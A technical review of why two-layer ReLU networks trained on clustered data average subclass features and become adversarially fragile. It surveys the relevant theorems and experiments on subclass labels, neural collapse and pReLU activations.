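Its output is 1 at every positive center and −1 at every negative center. A wide network can compute the same function because any number of neurons can share each of the two directions. Min and Vidal note that the sizes of the neurons' contributions, |v_j|‖w_j‖, only have to sum to √K1 for the positive neurons and √K2 for the negative ones.

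In such a network, each neuron gives the same output at all five centers of a class with five clusters. The hidden layer therefore does not indicate which cluster an example came from. This resembles neural collapse, in which the hidden activations of all examples in a class approach a single point late in training. *Neural Collapse Under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks for Orthogonally Separable Data* (Min et al., 2025) proves that gradient flow produces neural collapse when examples with the same label have positive inner products and examples with different labels do not. Noisy clusters with orthogonal centers violate this condition because two examples from different clusters of one class can have an inner product of either sign.

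### The conjecture

The conjecture of Min and Vidal about small initial weights says that gradient flow finds F when both layers of a bias-free ReLU network are trainable. After enough training, some multiple of the trained network f should be close to F on every input of length 1:

inf_{c > 0} sup_{‖x‖ = 1} |c f(x) − F(x)| ≪ 1.

The factor c removes the scale of f, which grows without limit during training. The bound covers inputs far from any cluster, so it also determines how f responds to perturbed examples. Agreement between f and F on the data alone would not determine this, because the nearest-center rule makes the same predictions as F on the data and is much more robust.

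If the conjecture holds, the robustness of F carries over to the trained network. For any ρ ≥ 0, a perturbation of length (1 + ρ)/√K along Σ_k y_k μ_k, with the appropriate sign, defeats F on a fresh example with probability at least

1 − 2 exp(−C d ρ²/(K α²)),

where C is a constant. Min and Vidal also show that F withstands perturbations slightly shorter than 1/√K. With ten clusters, α = 0.1 and d = 1,000, noise typically changes an example's distance to the decision boundary by only about 0.003.

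In their experiments, the trained ReLU network was close to F, and the estimated distance increased slightly with the noise. They left a proof to future work because earlier papers had proved convergence only for simpler data.

### The proof by Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues proved the conclusion in a closely related setting. Their network has m positive neurons and m negative neurons, with output weights fixed at 1/m and −1/m respectively. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the weight vectors and biases. The centers are exactly orthogonal, and α = 1. The formulas below use the paper's scale, in which the centers have length √d.

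Their Theorem 4.5 states that, after a suitable number of steps, every positive neuron satisfies with high probability

w ≈ (a/d) Σ_{k ≤ K1} μ_k,

and every negative neuron has the corresponding form with the same a. The number a is at least a positive constant. The errors in the weights and biases are small enough that each neuron's value changes by a vanishing amount on inputs of length √d. Theorem 4.6 follows directly: on all such inputs, the network differs from a multiple of F by an amount that tends to zero. In a 2025 poster, Min and Vidal credit this result for ReLU networks to Li and colleagues.

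#### Splitting the weights into centers and noise

Every gradient is a weighted sum of training examples, and each example is a center plus a noise vector ξ_i. At every step, a neuron's weight vector therefore has the form

w = w(0) + Σ_k a_k μ_k/‖μ_k‖² + Σ_i c_i ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖².

Suppose a positive example i activates a positive neuron. One step then raises c_i by

(η/(nm)) g_i ‖ξ_i‖², with g_i = 1/(1 + e^(−q_i))·e^(−q_i) = 1/(1 + e^(q_i)).

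Here g_i is the example's weight in the gradient, which is 1/2 at the start and falls as the confidence q_i rises. The same example raises the coefficient a_k of its cluster by almost the same amount, because the noise vector is about as long as the center. But every active example in the cluster contributes to a_k, while only example i contributes to c_i. If all the examples in the cluster are active, a_k is about n/K times as large as c_i, so the neuron learns the centers much faster than the noise of individual examples.

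The remaining step is to show that the coefficients a_k are equal for all clusters of a class. They could differ if a neuron were active on some clusters but not others, or if some examples had much larger weights g_i than others. Li and colleagues rule out both by induction over the training steps.

#### Every neuron becomes active on its whole class

Because the noise vectors have the same length as the cluster centers, each neuron very likely starts out active on at least n/(3Km²) examples from every cluster, even if its inner product with that cluster's center is negative. These examples pull a positive neuron toward the center of every positive cluster. If the initial weights are small enough, a single gradient step outweighs them, and every positive neuron becomes active on every positive example.

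For instance, one of their experiments used K = 10, d = 3,072, n = 1,000, m = 5, η = 0.001 and initial weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵. A neuron's initial value at an example is typically about 0.0008 in size, and the first step typically adds about 0.015 at examples of its own class. (The paper's stated condition, which limits the variance of the initial weights to order η/K⁵, is too weak for this part of the proof. The argument works if the standard deviation obeys that limit.)

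#### The examples stay in balance

If one example has a lower confidence than another, its weight g_i is larger, so its confidence rises faster and catches up. The proof shows that once the gap between two examples' confidences exceeds a small threshold, the next step cannot widen it. All the confidences therefore stay close together, and so do the weights g_i.

#### From balance to fragility

The rest of the proof has five steps:

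1. All positive neurons are active on all positive examples, the examples have nearly equal weights, and the clusters have nearly equal sizes. The coefficients a_k of the positive clusters are therefore nearly equal. The same holds for the negative neurons and clusters.
2. A negative example that activates a positive neuron lowers that neuron's coefficient for its cluster until the example no longer activates it, so this coefficient stays near zero. The confidence on every training example is then about a, and each step adds roughly (ηd/(Km))/(1 + e^a) to a. Thus a grows like the logarithm of the number of steps.
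3. The noise coefficients are small and the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, so their sum hardly affects the weight vector. What remains is the class average direction.
4. The noise of a fresh example is also nearly orthogonal to the weights, so the network classifies almost all fresh examples correctly.
5. A perturbation along the difference between the two class sums makes all the positive neurons inactive on a positive example and activates all the negative ones.

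The growth formula gives a confidence of about 1.7 after the 100 steps of the experiment above, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.17 per example. Averaging is therefore complete long before the late phase of training that the margin theorems describe.

The perturbation in step 5 has length 4/√K on the unit scale if the classes are balanced. With ten clusters, the length is 1.26, which is more than any classifier can withstand. Theorem 4.6 gives the sharper result that the trained network's robust radius approaches 1/√K, because the network is close to a multiple of F.

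The decomposition also shows why the biases do not help. A bias receives the same updates as the coefficients a_k, but without the factor d, so it equals its initial value plus (Σ_k a_k)/d. In the example, a positive neuron's bias rises by only about 0.003 while a reaches 1.7. The bias also moves in the wrong direction, since the robust network needs a negative bias of about the same order as a.

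### How restrictive the conditions are

Li and colleagues do not specify some of the constants in the theorem. The table compares the theorem's conditions with the experiment, with these constants set to 1 and logarithmic factors ignored.

| Quantity | Condition | For K = 10 | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | at least K¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 3,072 |
| Training examples n | at least K⁷ | 10⁷ | 1,000 |
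| Step size η | at most 1/d² | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻³ |
| Training steps T | from 1/η to e^√K | none | 100 |

For ten clusters, training would have to last at least 10²⁰ steps but no more than 24. On these assumptions, both bounds can be met only with more than about 46,000 clusters. The theorem therefore applies in the limit of many clusters and gives no definite result for ten.

The large powers of K keep small errors from adding up over the clusters. Random differences in cluster size are of relative order √(K/n), and examples from different clusters have small random inner products. With n = K⁷ and d = K¹⁰, both kinds of error are of order K⁻³ in the proof, up to logarithms. The upper limit on training time also helps control the errors, which grow with ln T. Li and colleagues note that their conditions may not be the tightest possible, and the experiment supports this because averaging occurred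 far outside them.

Averaging persisted when they used 50,000 training examples, made the centers half or twice as long relative to the noise, or let center lengths range from 0.6 to 1.4 times the original. It also persisted when the cosine between any two centers was 0.009, but this is a weak test of the orthogonality condition because random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.018 in absolute value.

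Two other differences matter more for the original conjecture, and the first is that the output weights are fixed. The speed at which a neuron's weight vector moves then does not depend on the vector's length, so the influence of the starting weights fades and all the neurons of a class become nearly identical. If the output weights are instead small and trainable, the neurons that start out active on more of their class come to dominate.

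The other difference is that the conjecture assumes small noise, while the proof uses noise vectors as long as the cluster centers to activate every neuron on part of every cluster. With α = 0.1, a neuron whose inner product with a center starts one standard deviation below zero is active on only about one in 10²³ of that cluster's examples, so no realistic training set would contain such an example. Min and Vidal's experiments show averaging at this noise level too, but a proof would need another way to activate the neurons. The conjecture as they stated it is therefore still open, even though its conclusion holds in the setting of Li and colleagues.

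### Finite and infinite training time

The theorem of Frei and colleagues covers every network to which infinitely long training can converge, but it does not identify which one results. Li and colleagues identify the network after a finite number of gradient descent steps, and they prove that training fits the data instead of assuming it. But their theorem requires small initial weights and a width proportional to the number of clusters, and it does not cover training beyond a maximum number of steps.

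A short calculation suggests that longer training would not undo the averaging. Take orthonormal centers and a bias-free network with output weights fixed at ±1/m, and require an output of at least 1 at each positive center. The average of max(0, w_r·μ_k) over the m positive neurons must then be at least 1 for every positive cluster k. The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so

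Σ_r ‖w_r‖² ≥ m K1.

Equality holds only if every positive neuron has the weight vector μ_1 + … + μ_K1, so only the averaging network maximizes the parameter-space margin. With one neuron per positive cluster (m = K1), each weight vector would have to be mμ_k, which makes the sum of squares m times as large. In this simplified case, margin maximization therefore favors the same direction that the neurons reach early in training.

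### Why separate directions are not enough

Pointing each neuron at a single center does not make a network of plain ReLU neurons without biases robust. Suppose each class has five clusters, all the centers are orthonormal, and an attacker adds a perturbation ρ to the positive center μ_1. Let ρ_k = ρ·μ_k.

**The averaging network.** The positive neuron's value is 1 + ρ_1 + … + ρ_5, and the negative neuron's value is ρ_6 + … + ρ_10. To make the two equal, the attacker needs

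−ρ_1 − … − ρ_5 + ρ_6 + … + ρ_10 = 1.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most √10 ‖ρ‖, so the perturbation must have length at least 1/√10 ≈ 0.316. Changing each inner product by 0.1 attains this minimum. Only reducing the positive neuron's output to zero would require a length of 1/√5 ≈ 0.447.

The bias-free network with one neuron per cluster and equal weights has a radius of 1/√(K2 + 1) = 1/√6 ≈ 0.408. At μ_1, the neurons of the other four positive clusters already output zero, so the attacker can use only six of the ten directions.

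Under the nearest-center rule, only the strongest competing center matters, so an attacker can use only two directions. The rule's robust radius is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, the limit that Min and Vidal proved for all classifiers.

The table shows the inner products of the perturbed input with the centers when each classifier reaches a tie.

| Classifier | Own center | Other positive centers | Negative centers | Length |
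|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging network | 0.9 | −0.1 each | 0.1 each | 0.316 |
| Separate neurons, no biases | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 each | 0.408 |
| Nearest-center rule | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 for one, 0 for the rest | 0.707 |

When each cluster has its own neuron, an attack can bring the two classes' scores to a tie while the neuron for the example's cluster is still five times as active as any neuron for the other class. The prediction fails because the network adds up the other class's five weak responses. Unequal weights don't help, since strengthening the neuron for one cluster makes the other class's clusters easier to attack.

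A robust network's neurons must also respond weakly or not at all to inputs from other subclasses. In Frei and colleagues' robust network, negative biases have this effect. An activation function that shrinks small responses relative to large ones can have a similar effect, and Min and Vidal's proof that separate neurons make a network robust applies only to such activations.

### Averaging in deep networks

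Li and colleagues argue that feature averaging is one of the principal causes of fragility in deep networks, but their theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer on orthogonal clusters. They conjecture that averaging takes more complex forms in deep networks. For example, a network might combine many local, meaningful features of an image into one feature that predicts the class well but is easy to change. They do not define this nonlinear averaging precisely, so the conjecture is hard to test.

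Their image experiments provide some evidence. In those that examine individual neurons, the inputs are features computed by a pretrained network, and the neurons tend to average the features of several classes when the labels are coarse. But an attacker changes the pixels, so averaging explains the fragility only if a small change in the pixels causes a large enough change in the features along the averaged direction. The theorems do not address whether it does.

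Li and colleagues also point to a 2024 study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Single neurons in CLIP often respond to several unrelated concepts, and in that study Gandelsman and colleagues used such combinations to generate images that CLIP misclassifies. For one image, generated from a description of a cat with elephants in the background, CLIP assigned a probability of 65% to "dog" and 35% to "cat". This shows that mixed features can cause errors, but the images are new scenes with visible objects, not small perturbations of existing images.

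Showing that averaging is a principal cause of adversarial vulnerability would require preventing it in a deep network, changing as little else as possible, and measuring how much of the vulnerability disappears. One could try to prevent averaging by using more detailed labels, because training would then reward distinguishing the subclasses.

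## Subclasses and the detail of the labels

With only two labels, a positive neuron averages the positive subclasses because examples from all of them affect its weights about equally during training. Li and colleagues also proved that if every subclass has its own label during training, each neuron learns a single subclass center, and that merging the outputs into two classes afterward gives a much more robust classifier.

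### The gradient with subclass labels

The network now has one output for each subclass,

f_j(x) = (1/h) Σ_r max(0, w_{j,r}·x),

with h neurons per output and no biases. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities:

p_j(x) = e^(f_j(x)) / Σ_k e^(f_k(x)).

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over the examples, where p is the probability of the correct subclass. A gradient descent step adds

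(η/(nh)) Σ_{i: w_{j,r}·x_i > 0} (t_ij − p_j(x_i)) x_i

to the weight vector w_{j,r}. Here t_ij is 1 if example i belongs to subclass j and 0 otherwise.

At the start of training, all outputs are near zero, so each of the K labels has a probability of about 1/K. With ten subclasses as labels, an example from subclass j pulls the neurons of output j toward it with a weight of 0.9, and an example from any other subclass pushes them away with a weight of 0.1, even if the two subclasses belong to the same class. With only two labels, every positive example that activates a positive neuron pulls it with a weight of 1/2.

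The push lowers a neuron's component along another subclass's center until examples from that subclass no longer activate the neuron. In the averaging proof, the same process keeps the negative centers out of the positive neurons' weights. As in that proof, after the first training step all neurons of output j are active on every example of subclass j, and the confidences of the training examples stay close together. On the unit scale, each weight vector therefore ends up close to aμ_j, where a is nearly the same for all subclasses and grows like the logarithm of the number of steps.

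### Merging the outputs

To choose between the original two classes, Li and colleagues add the probabilities of the positive subclasses and subtract those of the negative ones. They prove (Theorem 4.7) that this classifier has nearly perfect accuracy and withstands perturbations of constant length on the unit scale, however many subclasses there are. The assumptions about the data, the step size and the initial weights are the same as in the averaging theorem, so this theorem also gives no definite result for ten clusters. It requires at least K⁸/η training steps (up to a constant), compared with 1/η for averaging.

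The extra steps let a grow to at least 2 ln K. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes each output by at most a/5. The output for the correct subclass stays above 3a/4, while every other output stays below 3a/4 − ln K. After exponentiation, each wrong subclass has less than 1/K of the correct one's weight, so all the wrong subclasses together cannot outweigh it.

The softmax does the work that negative biases do in the hand-built robust network. With weight vectors aμ_j, the merged prediction is the sign of

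Σ_{k ≤ K1} exp(a max(0, μ_k·x)) − Σ_{k > K1} exp(a max(0, μ_k·x)).

This is almost the Bayes-optimal rule f*, with a in place of d/α². The exponential makes the strongest response dominate, so many weak responses no longer add up to a wrong answer. At a positive center, an attacker must make the largest negative response come within (ln K2)/a of the correct one, which takes a perturbation of length at least

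(1 − (ln K2)/a)/√2.

For a = 2 ln K, the radius is always above 0.35, so the proof's value of 0.1 is conservative. As a grows, the radius approaches 0.707.

Adding up the outputs f_j directly, without the softmax, would lose most of this benefit. The result would be the bias-free network with one neuron per cluster, whose radius shrinks like 1/√(K2 + 1).

### A fragile network that fits the subclass labels

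Subclass labels do not by themselves force a network to be robust. In Proposition 4.8, Li and colleagues construct a network that fits them almost perfectly and is still fragile. It has one neuron per output, and the neuron for subclass j has the weight vector

μ_j + Σ_l μ_l,

where the sum runs over all subclasses in the same class as j, including j itself. At its own center, the neuron's output is 2. The other neurons of the class output 1, and those of the other class output 0. The correct subclass wins, but every neuron also contains its class average direction.

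An attacker can exploit this shared direction. The shortest successful perturbation of a center has length 2/√(K + 6) if there are equally many positive and negative subclasses and the weights are large enough for the softmax to pick out the largest output. The table compares this length with those for the other networks, all measured from the exact centers.

| Network | 10 clusters | 100 clusters |
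|---|---|---|
| Two labels, averaging | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Separate centers, outputs added directly | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Proposition 4.8, large weights, softmax | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Separate centers, softmax with a = 2 ln K | at least 0.46 | at least 0.41 |
| Separate centers, softmax with very large a | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Gradient descent from small weights does not find the fragile network because each neuron is pushed away from the centers of all other subclasses, including those in the same class. The size of the weights also favors the robust network. Suppose each output has one neuron, and the correct output must exceed all others by at least 1 at every center. Outputs cannot be negative, so the correct one must be at least 1, which requires a weight vector of length at least 1. Only w_j = μ_j achieves this minimum. For ten clusters, the squared lengths then add up to 10, compared with 80 for the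 fragile network. With only two labels, the network that averages the centers has the smallest weights instead.

### Experiments with two and ten labels

To see which directions the neurons learn, Li and colleagues first measured the cosine between each weight vector and each cluster center on their synthetic data, which has ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. With two labels, each neuron had nearly equal cosines with all five centers of its class. A weight vector that was an exact average of five orthogonal centers would have a cosine of 0.45 with each. With ten labels, each neuron aligned with one center.

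They repeated the test on CIFAR-10, merging the first five classes into one and the last five into another. The inputs were features from ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier already trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network of 30 hidden neurons, trained only that network, and used each class's average feature vector as its center. The same contrast between averaging and separate directions appeared, and it appeared again with image features from CLIP and 1,000 hidden neurons. CLIP did not learn from CIFAR-10's labels, so those labels did not create the clusters in its features. Both tests examined the directions of the neurons and did not measure robustness.

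Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with either two or ten labels. The two-label tasks merged the ten classes into odd and even digits on MNIST, and grouped the classes the same way on CIFAR-10. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps on the input and keeps the total change within a limit. As the permitted perturbation grew, the networks trained on ten labels kept a higher robust accuracy than those trained on two, both on these datasets and on the synthetic data. The same was true on the two image datasets when the limit applied to each pixel.

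All these comparisons merged the ten-label networks by adding the outputs before the softmax, whereas the theorem adds the probabilities after it. With this method, the idealized radius for the synthetic data rises only from 0.32 to 0.41. The experiments therefore support the prediction that separate directions help, but they do not test the larger radius that the softmax makes possible.

Adversarial training on the synthetic data with only two labels also moved the neurons toward separate centers, though less completely than training with subclass labels did. It worked best with perturbations of length 40 (0.72 on the unit scale), which is close to the limit for any classifier. The resulting network was much more robust than the one trained ordinarily on two labels and slightly less robust than the one trained on subclass labels.

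The image experiments do not establish that less averaging caused the improvement, because ten labels also give the network more information about every image and can change the features in all its layers. Much of the fragility also remains when networks are trained with ten labels. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that standard attacks can reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to practically zero, and its CIFAR-10 networks learned from all ten labels. Either the ten classes contain further subclasses that the network averages, or much of the fragility has another cause.

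#### Labels for parts of objects

More detailed labels can also describe the parts of an object. Li and colleagues cite two studies that use such labels, by Sitawarin and colleagues in 2022 and by Xiao Li and colleagues in 2024. In both, a network learns to recognize an object by first identifying its parts. According to Li and colleagues, this improves robustness without additional images or a larger model.

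This evidence is less direct than the comparison of two and ten labels. One image contains several parts, while each example in the clustered model belongs to only one subclass. A part-based model also changes how the network reaches its decision, so its robustness may not come from the labels alone.

### Superclasses before subclasses

In the theorem, the subclass centers are orthogonal, so subclasses of the same class are no more alike than subclasses of different classes. Real subclasses of the same class often share features, and a network trained on detailed labels may learn these shared features first.

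A small calculation shows why. Suppose subclasses j and k have centers with inner product c, and both are orthogonal to all the others. Consider a neuron of output j that starts out active on both. Ignoring noise, its response to μ_k initially changes in proportion to

(1 − 1/K)c − 1/K.

The first term comes from the examples of subclass j, which resemble μ_k, and the second from the examples of subclass k, which push the neuron away. The response grows if c exceeds 1/(K − 1), which is 0.11 for ten labels and 0.001 for a thousand. With many labels, even slightly similar subclasses therefore reinforce one another at first. The push from subclass k becomes relatively stronger only once the network classifies subclass j with some confidence.

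In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) observed this order in image classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They grouped the classes into three superclasses: artifacts (522 classes), animals (398) and everything else (80). They counted a prediction as correct if the predicted class belonged to the right superclass. A 50-layer ResNet reached 95% of its best superclass accuracy after 6 epochs (passes through the training data). For random groups of the same sizes, it took 64 epochs, so the small number of groups does not explain the difference. The early advantage also appeared in three other architectures, on CIFAR-100 and in a text classification task.

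Malashin and colleagues also compared distances between classes in the network's features with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined. The network thus grouped its features by superclass early in training and partly lost this structure later as it separated the individual classes.

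These experiments did not measure robustness, but they suggest that the benefit of detailed labels could depend on training long enough for the subclasses to separate. This would agree with the longer training time in Theorem 4.7.

### Neural collapse and lost subclasses

In neural collapse, each class's activations in the last hidden layer approach a single point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal angles around their common average. With coarse labels, complete collapse would erase the differences between subclasses from this layer.

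Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet18 on the five labels until the usual measures indicated collapse, but the activations for each pair still formed two small clusters, one for each original class. These clusters persisted after 1,000 epochs. They recovered ten labels by clustering the activations without using the original classes, then trained a linear classifier on those labels. The classifier reached more than 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet18 trained on all ten original labels.

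This result is consistent with feature averaging. The averaging theorem allows small differences between a neuron's outputs at different subclass centers, and a new classifier can amplify these differences even if the original network's output hardly depends on them. A hidden layer can therefore contain information about subclasses that the network does not use for its predictions.

The timing differs from that in the two-layer theory. In the experiment, the activations first formed ten clusters and merged into five only after training accuracy reached 100%, whereas in the theorem of Li and colleagues, the neurons already point along the class averages while the loss is still substantial.

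#### A proof for two-layer networks

The neural collapse theorem of Min and colleagues covers bias-free networks with small initial weights, trained on data with positive inner products within each class and negative ones between classes. During alignment, each neuron becomes either active on only one class or inactive on all the data. From then on, the neurons for each class behave like a separate linear network. Margin maximization turns the weight vectors of these neurons toward the direction u that maximizes the smallest inner product with any example of that class.

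In the limit, the hidden activations of each class lie on one line from the origin. Their lengths can still differ, so they do not shrink to one point. The lines for different classes are perpendicular because ReLU outputs are never negative. In a test on the digits 0, 1 and 2, three directions described the hidden activations with a relative error of about 0.2%, compared with about 61% for the images themselves. For more than two classes, the theorem needs stronger conditions on the data and the initial weights.

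Orthonormal centers fall just outside the theorem's assumption. But inserting them into the formula for the limit makes u the class average direction and the network exactly the averaging network F. Collapse and feature averaging therefore describe the same solution in this borderline case.

#### Whether collapse causes fragility

Networks trained to be robust can also collapse. Su and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without adversarial training. In the ordinary networks, the activations of each class's images collapsed nearly to a point, but changing each pixel by at most 8/255 could move an image's activation almost exactly to another class's point. In the adversarially trained networks, the activations of the original and perturbed images collapsed to nearly the same points, though with more spread. Assigning each image to the nearest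 of these points gave a robust classifier. TRADES, another method of robust training, produced much less collapse while fitting the training data equally well.

A collapsed hidden layer can therefore occur in either a fragile or a robust network. Robustness depends on how far a small change in the input moves the activation, and the degree of collapse does not determine that distance. However, these networks were trained on the full set of labels, so the experiments do not show what happens when several subclasses collapse under one coarse label.

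The limit network of Min and colleagues gives a theoretical answer for the two-layer case. Suppose all examples have length 1, any two with the same label have an inner product of at least r, and the smallest inner product with u is the same in both classes. This smallest inner product with u is then at least √r, so changing the prediction for a training example takes a perturbation of length at least √r/2. When r = 0.25, the perturbation must have length at least 0.25, however many subclasses each class contains. If the subclasses are orthogonal, the smallest inner product with u falls to 1/√K1, and the perturbation needed to change a prediction gets shorter as the number of subclasses grows.

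In this model, collapse is thus harmless when the subclasses share a strong common direction, but averaging subclasses that have little in common makes the network fragile. For deep networks, the evidence shows only that collapse can accompany fragility, since no experiment described here varied subclass collapse while keeping the labels and the rest of training fixed.

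## Changing the activation function

Like detailed labels, a different activation function can prevent averaging, but it needs only the original two labels. In 2024, Min and Vidal proposed the polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, which weakens a neuron's response to inputs at a large angle to its weight vector. On clustered data, neurons then turn toward single subclass centers. In 2025, they proved that gradient flow on a pReLU network can come close to the best robustness possible for any classifier.

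### The pReLU network

For a power p ≥ 1, the network is

f_p(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, w_j·x)^p / ‖w_j‖^(p−1).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU network without biases. For an input of length 1, w_j·x equals ‖w_j‖ times the cosine of the angle between them, so neuron j contributes

v_j max(0, w_j·x) cos^(p−1)(x, w_j).

The last factor penalizes the angle between the input and the neuron's weight vector. With p = 3, a neuron keeps 88% of its ReLU output at 20°, 25% at 60° and 3% at 80°.

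Dividing by ‖w_j‖^(p−1) keeps each neuron's output proportional to ‖w_j‖. The network is therefore still homogeneous of degree 2, like a ReLU network with two trainable layers. Small initial weights again lead to an alignment phase followed by a growth phase.

### Turning toward the nearest center

During the alignment phase, a ReLU neuron turns toward the sum of the examples that activate it, each multiplied by its label. For a pReLU neuron and examples of length 1, the pull becomes

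D_p(w) = (g/n) Σ_{i: w·x_i > 0} y_i · p cos^(p−1)(x_i, w) · x_i,

and the direction equation keeps its form:

du_j/dt = s_j (D_p − (u_j·D_p) u_j).

With p = 1, every active example has the same weight in the pull. With a larger p, examples at a small angle to the neuron have more weight.

Suppose again that the training set consists of two orthogonal centers, μ_1 and μ_2, both positive. The table shows the pull on a positive neuron 30° from μ_1 and 60° from μ_2.

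| p | Weight of μ_1 | Weight of μ_2 | Angle between the pull and μ_1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45° | turns toward the average |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1 | 30° | does not turn |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 18° | turns toward μ_1 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 0.50 | 11° | turns toward μ_1 |

With p = 3 and the exponential loss, the neuron is within 10° of μ_1 by time 1.3 and within 1° by time 3.0. Its length has grown less than 4.5-fold by then, so a neuron that starts with length 10⁻⁷ is still tiny when it finishes turning. A neuron that starts at 44°, almost halfway between the centers, takes until time 5.6.

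The same happens with more clusters. Let c_k be the cosine between a positive neuron and the positive center μ_k. If the training examples are the exact centers, any two positive cosines satisfy

d ln(c_l/c_k)/dt = (gp/K) (c_l^(p−2) − c_k^(p−2)).

Suppose c_k is the larger of the two cosines. With p = 1, the right side is positive, so the cosines become equal and the neuron approaches the class average direction. With p = 2, their ratio never changes. For p > 2, the right side is negative, so the largest cosine grows relative to all the others until the neuron points at a single center.

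Theorem 2 of Min and Vidal (2024) establishes the local part of this behavior for small initial weights with |v_j| = ‖w_j‖, again with the exact centers as training data. A positive neuron at a small fixed angle to the class average direction moves closer to that direction when p = 1 and away from it when p ≥ 3. When p ≥ 3, a neuron that starts farther away can therefore never come closer than that angle. A neuron at a small angle to a positive subclass center moves closer to that center, but only when p ≥ 3. The theorem states this second result for every p, but in the two-center example, a ReLU neuron that starts 10° from μ_1 moves away from it, and with p = 2 the neuron stays where it is.

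A very large p would also stall training, because nearly all outputs and gradients would vanish. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random neuron and a center is typically about 0.03 in size, so the factor p cos^(p−1) is about 0.003 for p = 3 and 0.000005 for p = 5, compared with 1 for a ReLU neuron.

### Why the resulting classifier is robust

If the neurons for each center contribute equally in total, the network computes

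F_p(x) = Σ_{k ≤ K1} max(0, μ_k·x)^p − Σ_{k > K1} max(0, μ_k·x)^p.

Taking the p-th root of each class's sum before comparing them does not change the network's prediction. Each root is the p-norm of the responses to that class's centers. With p = 1 the network compares the sums of the responses, and as p increases it comes closer to comparing the largest response from each class, which is the nearest-center rule.

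A power of 2 is already enough for full robustness at the centers. Suppose an attacker adds ρ to the positive center μ_1, and let ρ_k = ρ·μ_k. The prediction can change only if

(Σ_{k > K1} |ρ_k|^p)^(1/p) ≥ 1 + ρ_1.

For p ≥ 2, the left side is at most the Euclidean length of the same numbers, so |ρ_1| plus that length must be at least 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖ρ‖ must then be at least √2/2, which is the largest radius any classifier can reach. For p = 1, the left side can be √K2 times the Euclidean length, which is why separate ReLU neurons without biases are fragile.

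With five separate ReLU neurons per class, the shortest attack produces a tie between one response of 5/6 and the sum of five responses of 1/6. After cubing, the large response is 0.579 and the five small ones sum to 0.023.

Noise reduces the radius slightly. For any δ between 0 and √2, Min and Vidal show that F_p withstands all perturbations of length (√2 − δ)/2 on a fresh example with probability at least

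1 − 2(K + 1) exp(−C d δ²/(2K²α²)).

For Gaussian noise, C can be 1/2. With ten clusters, d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, setting δ = 0.2 guarantees a radius of 0.607 for 99.9% of examples.

### The convergence theorem

These results describe F_p and how neurons behave near certain directions. Min and Vidal (2025) proved that training on noisy clusters brings the whole network close to F_p for every p > 2. Their Theorem 1 assumes gradient flow on the squared loss, exactly N training examples from each cluster, and a sufficiently small α. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, it also requires:

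- a dimension d of at least 1/α²
- between 1/α² and e^(1/α²) examples per cluster
- initial weights of order α^(8K), with |v_j| = ‖w_j‖
- a starting direction for each neuron that is clearly nearer to one center of its class than to the others, or clearly more than 90° from all of them, with at least one neuron nearest to each center

With high probability, there is then a period of training during which f_p differs from F_p by at most order α² on all inputs of length 1. According to Corollary 1, the network's robust radius during this period is

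√2/2 − O(α^(2/p)),

again up to logarithmic factors.

#### Alignment and growth

The proof follows the two phases of training. In the alignment phase, let c be the cosine between a neuron and its nearest center. Without noise, c increases at a rate of at least a constant times

p c^(p−1) (1 − c²).

Noisy examples and the network's small but nonzero output change this rate by terms of order α² or less. Since c starts at a constant size, these terms cannot reverse its growth until c is within order α² of 1. Reaching that point takes a time of order ln(1/α), while the weights stay small for a time of order ln(1/ε), where ε is the initial scale.

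In the growth phase, let z be the sum of ‖w_j‖² over all neurons aligned with one center. Because |v_j| = ‖w_j‖, z is also the network's output at that center, up to its sign and small errors. With time measured so that each cluster's loss is an average over its examples, z approximately follows

dz/dt = 2z(1 − z).

It first grows exponentially and then levels off at 1, the output of F_p at a center. Neurons that start more than 90° from every center of their class stay small.

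The proof must also show that the neurons keep their directions during growth. Once a neuron is nearly orthogonal to all other centers, their examples barely activate it, so its cosine falls at a rate of at most order α^min(p,4). Losing an alignment of order α² therefore takes time of order α^(−min(p−2, 2)), and the guarantee covers only this period.

### Testing the premises

With α = 0.1 and constants of 1, the conditions on the data are mild. They require 100 dimensions and at least 100 examples per cluster, while one of the paper's experiments used 1,000 dimensions and 500 examples per cluster. The upper limit on N ensures that every example is close enough to its center to activate the neurons aligned with it.

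The initial weights, however, are far smaller in the theory than in the experiment. For ten clusters and α = 0.1, α^(8K) is 10⁻⁸⁰, which is too small for a single-precision number, while the experiment used 10⁻⁷. Such small weights also take a long time to grow. The proof bounds the growth time by roughly 4 ln(1/ε), so with the other constants set to 1, the period covered by the guarantee exists only if α is below about 0.0004 for p = 3, or 0.03 for p ≥ 4.

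The radius also requires very small noise. To derive it, Min and Vidal show that a network within ν of F_p on the unit sphere has a radius of at least (√2 − 8ν^(1/p))/2. For p = 3 and ν = α², this is 0.52 when α = 0.01, but negative when α = 0.1. (The proof assumes that the output is proportional to the input's length, whereas a pReLU network's output grows with the p-th power of that length. The argument still works for pReLU with slightly different constants.)

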